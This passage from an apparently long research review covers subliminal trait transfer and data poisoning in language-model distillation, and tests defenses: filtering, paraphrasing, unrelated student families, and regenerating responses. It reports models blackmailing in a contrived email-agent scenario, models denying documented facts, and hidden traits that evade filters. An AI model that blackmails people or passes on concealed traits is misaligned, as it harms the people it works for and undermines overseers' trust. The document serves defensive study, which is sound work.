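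Filters also fail on datasets other than Alpaca and with other targets. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), preferences for animals survived both rule-based matching and a GPT-4.1 judge in all eight new tasks the researchers tried. They also introduce STIFLE, a method they report can identify and prevent the transfer without harming task performance.

### Why did the filters miss the trait?

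One explanation is that the filters weren't good enough. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy questions whether the results of Draganov and colleagues are sound, and points to a screenshot from Blank and Bhatia's work that suggests the filters missed ordinary associations, such as London with rain or fish with chips. If so, the student learned from traces that a reader could have noticed, and a better filter might remove them.

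Draganov and colleagues had already conceded part of this in 2025, when they wrote that a reader who knows what to look for can find subtle references. They published some of the more obvious ones. Asked for a metaphor for winter, the UK teacher offered "A grey, tweed cloak." The New York teacher repeatedly recommended public transit as a solution to climate change, and the Stalin teacher often used the phrase "forging ahead". *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, which came out before Conmy's post, replies to earlier readers with similar doubts. Its case against leftover cues is that the trait survived both paraphrasing and the strict judge, which Draganov and colleagues took to mean that nobody knew what the poison was.

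The judge deleted at most 5.8% of the examples, so its failure is weak evidence against leftover cues. Paraphrasing is even weaker evidence, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. GPT-5.1-mini removed some very British wording, changing "bin liners" to "trash bags" and "Oh, love, how dreadful" to "Oh, dear, that's awful", but it can't remove the word "tweed" from a description of a tweed cloak without changing the answer. If the trait lies partly in which examples, images and recommendations the teacher chooses, it should survive paraphrasing in a weakened form, which is roughly what happened.

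The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Draganov and colleagues suggest in their paper that models may learn common associations during pretraining which link subtle patterns of wording and framing to each target, and that the poison's survival under paraphrasing fits this idea. In the discussion under their follow-up post, they agreed that some such associations must exist, but found this explanation unsatisfactory because it doesn't let anyone identify a poisoned dataset without knowing the target, or locate the poison in the data. The open question is whether the cues in individual examples are strong enough for any filter to act on.

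Filtering might miss a trait because each example carries only weak evidence of it, even when the dataset as a whole carries strong evidence. Suppose the classifier labels an example's source correctly 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four labels, at 17.5% each. Over 1,000 examples from one source, it would choose the right label about 300 times and each wrong label about 175 times, give or take around 15. The most common label would therefore identify the source almost every time. A student model can similarly learn from weak evidence across many examples, while a filter has to judge each example separately.

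Readers of the 2025 post tried something like this vote. One gave Claude Opus 4.5 an account of the experiment with the target's name removed, and the first 1,000 examples from each dataset, minus the most obvious ones. The model correctly identified the United Kingdom and New York, answered "Russia" for the Stalin data, and failed on Reagan and Catholicism. One of its guesses for the Catholic dataset was that it promoted brevity. In a harder version, Draganov and colleagues had told Claude only that the dataset was meant to make a model concise and might be poisoned. Claude then recognized only Stalin's among the three datasets identified in the reader's test. It concluded that the New York data promoted hallucinations and that the UK data were meant to damage a model's skill at design tasks. Reading many examples together clearly helps, but a builder with no prior suspicion would still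 miss most of these traits. Even a correct guess shows only that the dataset is biased, not which examples to delete.

Conmy's own experiments also suggest that a stricter filter is unlikely to be enough. They are especially useful because the traits occurred naturally in the teachers and the students came from other model families, so patterns specific to a shared base model probably didn't carry the traits. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B-Base trained on answers from a Gemma model that tends to express distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Conmy first deleted the 1,011 of 20,000 training examples in which a judge found negative emotion of 1 or more on a scale of 10. The student still averaged 0.68 on that scale, well above a student of a Llama teacher. Deleting all 1,988 examples that the judge flagged in any of several passes lowered the average only to 0.63, a difference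 within the variation between training runs. Nearly all of the newly flagged examples had never scored above 2, so the stricter filter mostly caught borderline cases.

In another of Conmy's experiments, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The training prompts hardly touched on China, and a classifier flagged only 4 of 20,000 examples. After Conmy deleted them, a Llama student still denied about 35% of the facts in the test, compared with about 1% before training. Conmy mentions early follow-up work by Helena Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente suggesting that more general political content may be the cause. If so, the cue would be in the meaning of text that isn't about China, and a filter for China-related text would miss it.

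Deleting the examples closest to the trait can fail even when researchers correctly identify which ones matter. In the blackmail scenario, Conmy found that role-play prompts were involved and removed all 844 of them. The student's rate of blackmail was 26.2% with them removed and 25.8% with them left in. Google DeepMind saw the same thing with Gemini. Dropping prompts in which an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on the student's refusal to believe the current date, and dropping role-play prompts had almost no effect on blackmail. One possible reason its researchers give is that the remaining examples may contain very mild versions of the trait. Another is that the student may infer from all of the data together what sort of assistant would write this way, and then behave like that assistant in situations the data never covered. If the second explanation is right, deleting 5% or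 10% of the examples won't work, because a filter would have to change the overall impression the data give.

### Who does the paraphrasing?

The paraphrasing in the main test was done under favorable conditions, in that GPT-5.1-mini had no known attachment to any of the targets. What such a paraphraser can remove has a limit that follows from information theory. Let $Z$ be the teacher's trait, $Y$ its response, $M$ the meaning of the response, and $Y'$ the paraphrase. If the paraphraser worked from the meaning alone and had no connection to the teacher, then

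$$I(Z;Y') \le I(Z;M) \le I(Z;Y),$$

where $I(A;B)$, the mutual information, measures how much one can learn about $A$ by looking at $B$. The paraphrase could reveal nothing about the trait beyond what the meaning of the original reveals. An ideal paraphraser would therefore wipe out any pattern in the teacher's choice between equally good words, including patterns that only a student with the same base model could pick up. It would leave everything that the teacher expressed through its choice of content.

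Real paraphrasers fall short of the ideal because they see the original wording and reuse some of it. In the answer about forgotten party tasks, the paraphraser left "Extension cords" unchanged. Short factual answers leave little room for change, so "Charlotte Bronte" became "By Charlotte Bronte". Number lists can't be paraphrased at all, since the digits are the content. Code can be partly paraphrased, because a model can rename variables and reorder steps but has to keep the program working. A careless paraphrase can also damage a correct answer, so the method may make the student somewhat less capable.

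The limit also assumes that the paraphraser is neutral. If it has a trait of its own, it can pass that trait on through every response it rewrites. Gisler and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences written by Claude, for instance about how microscopes magnify small objects, under a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal. The task instruction required strict faithfulness to the original. A judge discarded any paraphrase with a fidelity score of 0.95 or lower, and keyword filters removed references to the animal. A second judge rescored the accepted paraphrases and rejected only about 2%. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. When the animal was the dolphin, this student's preference for dolphins was 19 points higher than that of a student trained on paraphrases from a model without the prompt.

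Gisler and colleagues also searched for words that the dolphin-loving model used more often than a model without the preference. The best candidate was "wave", which appeared five times in 10,000 paraphrases instead of once, and it fit the context each time, as in a description of sound. This difference is far too small to explain the effect. Among the accepted paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins, they found only seven, about 0.3%, that softened the insult. Training on text about dolphins doesn't explain the effect either, because neutral paraphrases of the same insults left the student's preference almost unchanged, at 34.4% compared with 31.8% before training.

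The result has limits besides the weak transfer for most other animals. No human raters checked the paraphrases for fidelity. The system prompt also told the model to imbue its answers with love for the animal, which is a stronger push than an accidental bias would give. And since the paraphraser and the student were the same model, the result doesn't show whether the preference would transfer to a student from another family. Blank and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations accounts for most of the transfer in paraphrased data, as it does for number lists. This makes it more likely that the preference was transmitted through patterns specific to the shared network, which even a perfect check of meaning would miss.

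A misaligned paraphraser can also pass on misalignment. A misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B reworded Alpaca answers, and a judge removed the visibly misaligned ones. A student trained from the original Llama model on the remaining answers gave misaligned answers about 5.5% of the time, up from 0.3%. This test was less strict than the one with dolphins, because some of the transfer could have come from bad content that the judge let through. Before filtering, the paraphraser had turned some sensible health advice into bad advice, and the examples that passed the filter averaged only about 80 out of 100 for alignment, just above the cutoff of 78.

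Another defense is to reword the *prompts* and leave the teacher's responses unchanged, so that the student learns to produce each response after a different prompt from the one the teacher answered. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that this reduced transmission. The finding makes sense for patterns specific to a base model. Schrodi and colleagues had traced much of the signal in number lists to relatively few tokens, at points where teachers with different biases would have written different things. Which token a model favors there depends on all the preceding text, including the prompt. If the prompt changes, shifting toward the teacher's preference may no longer be the easiest way for the student to fit those tokens.

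There is no reason to expect rewording the prompt to help with subtle cues in the meaning of the responses. A response that mentions a tweed cloak still mentions it when the request for a metaphor is worded slightly differently. Prompt rewording therefore works best when the student shares the teacher's base model and the responses must stay unchanged, as with number lists or verified solutions to math problems. It also takes little compute, since prompts are often much shorter than responses.

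The choice of paraphraser matters at least as much as the instruction it receives. Having the teacher reword its own answers is close to useless, because the new wording comes from the same biased source. This mistake is easy to make in a pipeline that uses one strong model for every step. Another model from the same developer may be little better if it learned from the same teacher. The safest choice is a model that tests free of the suspected trait and doesn't share a base model with the likely students, so that any quirks in its wording have less chance of carrying over. High fidelity scores aren't a substitute for choosing the paraphraser this way, since the dolphin paraphrases had excellent scores. A builder who trusts another model that much could also have it answer the prompts itself, which would replace the teacher's choice of content as well as its wording.

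## Does a student from a different model family avoid the teacher's traits?

A developer who can't clean the data well can instead choose a student unrelated to the teacher. This leaves the teacher's responses unchanged and takes little extra work if a suitable model is available. It works well, though not perfectly, against patterns specific to the teacher's base model, but does little against traits expressed in the meaning of ordinary prose. It is also hard to tell whether two models are related, because their names don't reliably show it.

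### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the role of the base model. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start, and let $\Delta$ be the small change that gives the teacher its trait. The student then takes one small gradient step to imitate the teacher's output on some input $x$, which changes its weights by $\delta$. According to the theorem,

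$$\delta \cdot \Delta \ge 0.$$

Imitating the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to the trait, never moves the student away from the teacher. If the teacher's change was a single gradient step, a positive product also means that the student gets better at whatever the teacher had trained to do, such as naming owls.

The core of the proof is short, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it in symbols. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The trait has changed the teacher's output on $x$ by about $J\Delta$. The student still gives the old output, so this difference is its error. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, its step is

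$$\delta = \eta J^\top J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The same $J$ appears twice, first to turn the teacher's change in weights into a change in output, and then to turn the student's error back into a change in weights. A student with a different base model has a different Jacobian, $K$, and its outputs differed from the teacher's by some amount $r$ before the teacher acquired the trait. Its step is $\eta K^\top(J\Delta + r)$. The inner product of this step with $\Delta$ is no longer a square, so it can be negative. If the two networks have different shapes, the inner product is undefined.

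A toy model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how a student can inherit a trait from unrelated data. Suppose the model's preference for owls is $u$ and its tendency to write the digit 7 is $uv$. The base model has $u=0$ and $v=2$, so both quantities are zero. The teacher's training raises $u$ to 0.1, which also raises its digit tendency to 0.2. A student with the same base model then trains only on the teacher's digits. Changing $v$ has no effect while $u$ is zero, so the student can only fit the digits by changing $u$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises $u$ by $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, and further steps bring it to about 0.1, which gives the student roughly the teacher's preference for owls.

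A second base model has $u=0$ and $v=-2$. Its fondness for owls and its digit tendency both start at zero, as in the first model. To raise $uv$ to 0.2, a student trained from this base model has to lower $u$. Its first step takes $u$ to −0.04, and it ends near −0.1. The student imitates the digits just as well but comes to dislike owls. The two base models have the same architecture and behave identically before training, so the only assumption that fails is that teacher and student have the same Jacobian. In real networks with billions of weights, if the models are unrelated, one would expect the pushes toward and away from the trait to mostly cancel out.

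Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, also call shared initialization a strict prerequisite, in their case for a small image classifier that Cloud and colleagues had studied. The classifier has ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to classify digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it learns to classify digits too. In the derivation, the influence of the extra outputs on the digit outputs takes the form $MM^\top$, a matrix times its own transpose, which can't push the student away from the right answer. Without shared starting weights, the second factor is no longer the transpose of the first, so this guarantee no longer holds.

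The theorem covers a single step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the same kind of classifier through all of its training. Over 100 runs, the students reached an average accuracy of 55.3% on digits. Their updates were aligned with the trait on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. When the researchers removed the aligned part of each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance, and the students still matched the extra outputs as well as before. Very weak but persistent alignment was therefore enough to transfer the skill.

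Shared starting weights don't guarantee transfer, however, because $J\Delta$ can be close to zero. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students with the same starting weights to copy only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Students with a small, fully connected network made the clothing error about 41% as often as their teachers. Students with a convolutional network, a common design for images, almost never made it, because the change in the teachers' weights barely affected their digit outputs.

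### How well does the defense work on number lists?

Cloud and colleagues tested the prediction with number lists. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on a favorite animal to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. Transfer also generally failed between different GPT models, so sharing a developer was not enough. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

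This pattern fits the steering-vector account of Blank and colleagues, in which the student picks up the teacher's shift in activations from its side effects on the digits. To see whether those side effects differ between models, they found the directions for ten traits, four animals and six emotions, in both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They then had each model predict text that one of the two had written with the trait, and compared its average loss without its own direction added, $L_0$, to its loss with the direction added, $L_1$:

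$$\text{relative reduction} = \frac{L_0-L_1}{L_0}.$$

A positive value means that leaning toward the trait makes the text easier to predict, which would lead a student to acquire the trait. The directions improved prediction most reliably on text from the same model. OLMo's directions made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, much as raising $u$ would have hurt the second student in the toy example. But for two related models, OLMo-3 Instruct and OLMo-3 Think, each model's directions made the other's numbers easier to predict.

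This test didn't involve training a student, and it probably understates what a student could learn from prose. OLMo's directions had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's unfiltered prose, even though some of that prose expressed the trait openly. A student trained on openly cheerful text would presumably become more cheerful, whatever its model family.

Later experiments found some transfer between families even through numbers. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B student and a Qwen2.5-7B student on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B teacher. The Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. The Qwen student named it in 57% to 80%, depending on the LoRA settings. If the Llama rate was 3% and a clean control would have scored zero, transmission to the Llama student was about 4% to 5% of transmission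 to the Qwen student. The true share could be smaller, because the Llama student had no clean control. A reduction of this size would be a strong result for a defense, but it comes from one training run per setting. Two runs per student on 200,000 of the lists showed a similar gap between the families.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports the most systematic test, which used small models that exist in several versions. Versions of Pythia-160M differ in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Versions of OLMo-1B differ in their starting weights, their pretraining text, or both. The researchers trained students under many settings on number lists from teachers that favored a particular animal, then counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

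| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: the whole model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo: pretraining text only | 48% | 3.4 points |
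| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia-160M paired with Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia paired with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even in the last row, 774 students beat every control, when chance alone would rarely have produced more than 229, so unrelated students can still pick up the teacher's traits. Most of the gains were small, and the medians include only students that beat every control. A few gains were large, up to 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither their starting weights nor their data order, and up to 19 points between Pythia and OLMo. The strongest results for Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would probably notice. The OLMo students showed almost no such damage.

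None of this contradicts the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for transfer, not a necessary one. The condition requires the teacher and student to have the same weights when the trait training begins, so two models that shared only their random weights before pretraining don't meet it. Sharing those random weights made a clear difference in Pythia but not in OLMo.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network that scrambles a bias into shifts in its output, so that only a student with the same internal structure can trace the shifts back to the bias. This would explain why shuffling the teacher's numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments on larger, instruction-tuned models. It fits Pythia less well. Replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws at the same overall frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the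 transfer between identical Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia therefore comes from which numbers the teacher overuses. Different models could have learned some of the same associations between numbers and animals from human writing, such as cats and the number nine. If so, number frequencies could carry a weak preference from one family to another, but nobody has shown this.

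Using another family is a much weaker defense when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. In the same study, students wrote their own continuations of ordinary text and learned from a bear-loving teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher transmitted more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's base model. Much of this signal was probably ordinary content, because a bear-loving teacher can raise the probability of "bear" even where the text never mentions bears. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M once the researchers excluded animal names from the loss.

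Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. With this method, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A test of one teacher and student therefore may not apply if the two models swap roles.

### Why does prose cross between families?

Choosing a student from a different model family can fail completely as a defense when the training data is ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues trained students from several families on 20,000 examples from their filtered Gemma-3-12B datasets favoring Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. Llama-3.1-8B then named Reagan as its favorite 74% of the time and Catholicism 40% of the time, while Qwen3-14B named them 96% and 12% of the time. Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the three students that shares the teacher's brand name, named Reagan 6% of the time and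 Catholicism 38% of the time. Students trained on clean data never named either one. Conmy found that naturally occurring traits also cross between families, using students of Gemma and Qwen teachers.

The most likely reason is that the cues are in the meaning of the text, which unrelated models interpret in much the same way. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found such words in about one of every 200 examples in the published Catholicism data. A different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of a sample of these examples but only 2% of the examples without such words. When they regenerated the dataset with the same teacher and used Gemini as the filter, a student, trained with a rank-1 adapter, named Catholicism about half as often. This was a single run, and the teacher and student were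 both Gemma-3 models, but the result supports the view that a good part of the signal was readable in the text.

The toy model can show the difference if $u is now fondness for Britain and we add a third output, the tendency to write "bin liners", which also equals $u$. Every model learned this link from the same fact, that British people use the phrase, so the link doesn't depend on $v$. A teacher with $u=0.1$ writes "bin liners" a little more often, and a student that trains on this phrase will raise its own $u$ toward 0.1 whether its $v$ is 2 or −2. If the data also contain digits, the phrase and the digits push $u$ in opposite directions in the student with $v=-2$, and the result depends on how strong each push is.

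Whether a trait transfers across model families does not depend only on whether the training data is numbers or prose. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano on ordinary instruction answers from the Qwen3.6 teacher that had learned to count letters. The student scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. This shows no sign of transfer, because with 3,300 test questions, sampling error alone is about 0.7 points on the difference between student and control. The comparable Qwen student had clearly outscored its control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

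The answers in that experiment were readable prose, but skill at counting letters presumably has little effect on the meaning of answers about other things. The trait therefore probably passed to the Qwen student through patterns specific to the base model, which a Nemotron student couldn't use. But the untrained Qwen model was already better at counting letters than Nemotron, so the teacher's text may instead have strengthened a skill that Nemotron mostly lacked. Testing an unrelated student that starts at a similar level to Qwen would help separate the two explanations.

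A student's model family matters most when the trait has little to do with the meaning of the text, as with number lists, code or a narrow skill. Political sympathies, tone and attitudes toward the user affect what a teacher chooses to say, so they can reach any student that understands the language. According to Feng and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2026) also found that influence through numbers carries over to a different model less readily than influence through natural language.

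A developer could estimate how much of a trait depends on the base model by training two students on the same data, one with the teacher's base model and one from another family, and comparing each with its own clean control. A large gap between the two students would suggest patterns specific to the base model. The estimate would be rough because students differ in how easily they acquire a given trait. Qwen3-14B picked up the Reagan preference more strongly than Llama did and the Catholic preference less strongly, although neither came from the teacher's family.

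### What does a developer need to know about lineage?

To use this defense, a developer needs to know which pretrained network each model came from. A company can train two unrelated networks and sell them under one name, or fine-tune a single network into products with different names. A model that another company has fine-tuned and renamed is still related to the original. Comparing parameter counts can rule out a simple copy, but it can't show whether one model was derived from the other in some other way.

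For closed models, information about the starting weights is often unavailable. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share a checkpoint, which probably explains a pattern in the experiments, but a developer going by version numbers would have missed the connection. Records for open models can be wrong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that a set of published Pythia models, supposedly made with different random starting weights, had not used different ones, so two models had to be retrained for a proper comparison.

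When records of the models' origins are missing, a developer can test for shared ancestry by giving the proposed teacher a preference for an animal, training the proposed student on the teacher's number lists, and comparing the student with a clean control. Strong transfer suggests that the models are related, but weak transfer is less informative because some models are poor at passing on or acquiring traits. For example, numbers from a teacher built on an early version of Pythia-160M had more effect on later versions than on a student built on that same early version. It makes sense to try several animals and, if possible, to include a student with the teacher's own base model to confirm that the numbers can transmit a preference at all.

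It is unclear how far two related models must diverge before the risk becomes small. The theorem only covers small changes. In Zhang and Chen's classifier experiments, transfer weakened once the teacher had moved very far from the shared starting point. Long separate training after a common checkpoint might reduce the risk for language models too. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could still pass traits to each other after OpenAI had trained each into a finished product. Until someone measures this, it is safer to treat any two models with a common pretrained ancestor as related.

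Dataset publishers can't rely on this defense, because other people choose the students. The risk is especially high for an open dataset from a popular open-weight teacher, since many users will fine-tune that teacher's base model. Publishers can name the base model so that users can avoid it, but that only helps those who read the description and have another suitable model.

A student with an unrelated base model may already have trained on the teacher's outputs. Olmo 3 has its own base model, but some of its training responses came from QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. If a developer picks Olmo 3 as an independent student for a QwQ teacher, it may already have absorbed some of QwQ's habits through the meaning of the text. An ordinary test could miss this, because if the student and its clean control both have the trait before the experiment, the difference between them will be small and the new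 data will look harmless. The developer should test the student for the trait before any new training and compare it with a model that has had no contact with the teacher's text.

Earlier training on a teacher's outputs might also make a student more sensitive to that teacher's statistical patterns, but there is little theoretical reason to expect this, because a student can match a model's outputs without matching its weights, as the second student in the toy example does. Blank and colleagues' results are also weak evidence against it, since Olmo 3's directions made Qwen2.5's numbers harder to predict even though Olmo 3's training included Qwen-written text. But Qwen2.5-7B and QwQ-32B are different models. A direct test would be to train an unrelated student on a large body of one teacher's clean text, then check whether number lists from a biased version of that teacher affect the student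 more than they did before this training.

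## Does regenerating the responses with a trusted model remove the trait?

A dataset builder who has no control over the student model can still regenerate the responses, which means keeping the prompts, discarding the suspect teacher's responses and having a trusted model write new ones. Unlike paraphrasing, regeneration doesn't preserve the content of the teacher's responses. The builder can regenerate every response or make a targeted swap, replacing only those that seem to contribute to a particular trait. Targeted swaps have worked far better in tests than deleting the same examples, though some of the trait can remain.

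The case for regenerating everything is simple. Let $Z$ be the suspect teacher's trait, $X$ the prompts and $Y'$ the new responses. Then

$$I(Z;X,Y') = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y'\mid X) = I(Z;X).$$

The term $I(Z;Y'\mid X)$ is zero because the trusted model receives only the prompts. Any information the new dataset contains about the suspect teacher's trait must therefore come from the prompts, and there is none if people chose them without the teacher's involvement. The argument fails if the trusted model was once trained on the suspect teacher's outputs. It also doesn't cover any traits of the trusted model itself.

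### Why can replacement work where deletion fails?

Replacing a response with one from a trusted model gives the student a different answer to learn from. If the example is simply deleted, the student's behavior in that situation depends on the remaining examples, all of which the same teacher generated.

A rough model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the student's tendency in a new situation is a weighted average of the tendencies $f_i$ in its training examples, where the weight $w_i$ is larger for more similar examples:

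$$\hat f = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the new situation resembles role-play, so role-play examples have 80% of the weight and all other examples have 20%. The suspect teacher's answers all score 1 and the trusted model's all score 0. With the original data, the student scores 1. If the builder deletes the role-play examples, the student still scores 1, because the numerator and denominator both shrink to 0.2. If the trusted model answers the role-play prompts instead, the student scores 0.2. Deletion would help somewhat if the teacher's other answers showed the trait only faintly. Real students are more complicated than this example, but the experimental results look a lot like it.

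### Google DeepMind's swaps

Supervised fine-tuning is a sensible stage at which to try regenerating responses. Google DeepMind compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two sets behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, so most of the behavior that mattered was already there before reinforcement learning.

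Its interpretability team then looked for the source of three traits that Gemini had after fine-tuning. The researchers tested for negative emotion by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong, as Conmy did. They measured date confusion by asking for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026 and counting how often the model doubted that it was 2026. They tested for blackmail with a modified version of a contrived scenario from Anthropic, in which a model working as an email agent discovers an affair that it could use as leverage.

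Google DeepMind took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and paired them with four sets of responses: Olmo's own, and one set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Since the prompts were identical, any difference between the students had to come from the responses.

The student of Gemini 3.1 Pro had both date confusion and the tendency to blackmail, while the student trained on Olmo's responses had neither, so Gemini's pretraining hadn't made these traits inevitable. Across the students of Gemini, Kimi and GLM, scores tended to rise and fall with those of the teachers, though students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, so patterns specific to a shared base model are an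 unlikely explanation for the inherited traits.

The researchers next mixed the two sets by randomly choosing the Gemini or the Olmo response for each prompt. Date confusion rose roughly linearly with the share of Gemini responses. The blackmail results were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini responses seemed to be enough to produce the behavior. A developer who regenerated a random half of a dataset could therefore expect to remove about half of a trait like date confusion, but perhaps much less of a trait like blackmail.

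Targeted swaps did better. A judge picked out the 540 prompts where either model's response involved role-play and the 734 where either response mentioned a date. For each group, the researchers tried four datasets:

- Gemini's responses to the group and Olmo's to everything else
- Olmo's responses to the group and Gemini's to everything else
- Gemini's responses throughout, with the group deleted
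- Olmo's responses throughout, with the group deleted

The student blackmailed when Gemini answered only the role-play prompts, but not when Olmo's teachers answered those prompts and Gemini answered the other 9,460. Date confusion likewise depended on which model answered the date prompts. Yet, as noted earlier, deleting either group of prompts had almost no effect. The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play a role, and that a student that learns this inclination also learns to blackmail.

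They also tried prompts where either model refused (210), refusals within the WildGuardMix safety prompts (89), and prompts where either response mentioned that the situation might be a simulation (2,327). None of these changed date confusion more than expected from the amount of data, but almost all affected blackmail. Adding Gemini's responses to just the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail. Role-play is therefore not the only source of the blackmail, and a builder who replaced only the role-play responses would be relying on the other sources being weak.

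The Gemini student trained on Olmo's responses noticed that blackmail was possible slightly less often than the other students. When it did notice, it was the least likely to go through with it, so the swap did more than make the student less capable of spotting the opportunity. The finished Olmo model, by contrast, almost never noticed the opportunity, which is probably why it didn't blackmail anyone.

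Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts with Olmo's, and after that it hardly mattered which teacher had written the responses. Gemini also scored significantly higher than Olmo's base model after both had trained on the same Olmo data, which suggests that part of the trait comes from pretraining. The most direct test of regeneration would be to have another model answer Gemini's original prompts, but the researchers didn't try this. Regeneration should help if those prompts had drawn frustrated answers from the teacher, but it may not help at all if the prompts give the student too little guidance on how to react to criticism.

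### Conmy's replication with open models

Outsiders can't fine-tune Gemini's base model, so Conmy tried the same idea with models that anyone can download. Conmy also published 77 sets of weights from the experiments in *Hereditary Weights*, so other researchers can check the student models directly.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma-4-31B, which blackmails essentially every time in a version of the scenario where its instructions to serve American interests conflict with its situation. It answered 20,000 prompts from the same mix as Olmo's fine-tuning data. The student was Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. It blackmailed in 7 of 150 trials (4.7%) before training on those answers and in 116 of 450 (25.8%) afterward. The rates for the three training runs ranged from 21% to 31%.

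Deleting the 844 role-play prompts didn't lower the student's blackmail rate. When Conmy instead kept them and had Qwen3.5-9B answer them, the rate fell to 8.7%, well below the range of the undefended runs, even though the swap changed only 4.2% of the data. Using the untrained student's rate as the baseline instead of a clean control, the residual transmission is $(8.7-4.7)/(25.8-4.7)$, or about 19%. Qwen3.5-9B itself blackmails in only 2% of trials, so the student's rate was still about four times as high. The remaining transmission most likely comes from the 19,156 responses that Gemma still wrote.

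The effect also depended on the student. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, trained on Gemma's responses, blackmailed in at most 1% of trials, and in one trial it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal. A small Llama model blackmailed in 1 in 30 trials, but nearly half of its outputs in the scenario broke down into gibberish. Neither student could be used to test whether regeneration removes the trait, because the trait hadn't transferred to them.

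Few of the training prompts in the censorship experiment touched on China, so there were almost no relevant responses to swap. Conmy therefore wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the data. When Qwen3.5-9B, the censoring teacher, answered them, the share of documented facts that the Llama student denied rose from about 35% to 48%, close to the teacher's 44%. When Gemma-3-27B answered them honestly, the share fell to about 5%, compared with about 1% before any training.

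This is a large effect for about 3% of the data. The test questions were not among the new prompts, but they covered the same subject, so the student may have learned to be honest only about China. The other 20,000 responses still came from Qwen. If they give the student a broader habit of siding with a government's version of events, that habit could show up on other topics. For this reason, Conmy describes the setup as a good testbed for "whack-a-mole" fixes.

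Conmy compared two teachers across the whole dataset for only one trait, negative emotion, and that comparison amounts to a test of full regeneration. Gemma's student showed more distress than Llama's, even after Conmy adjusted for the length of the students' replies. This seems to conflict with the Gemini result, where the choice of teacher hardly mattered, but the two experiments used different teachers and students. Regeneration can also only remove distress that the original responses introduced. If Gemini's pretraining already inclines it toward distress, no choice of teacher will eliminate it.

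Conmy also tested one explanation of how a student could still pick up the trait after deletion. The Qwen student might infer from the data that it is Gemma, and then imitate what it has read about Gemma's behavior. Deleting every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but its responses showed just as much distress.

No one has independently replicated the date confusion finding. Conmy looked for it in 704 responses from 11 Google models and found no cases, even in Gemini 3 Flash, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

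### Replacing every response

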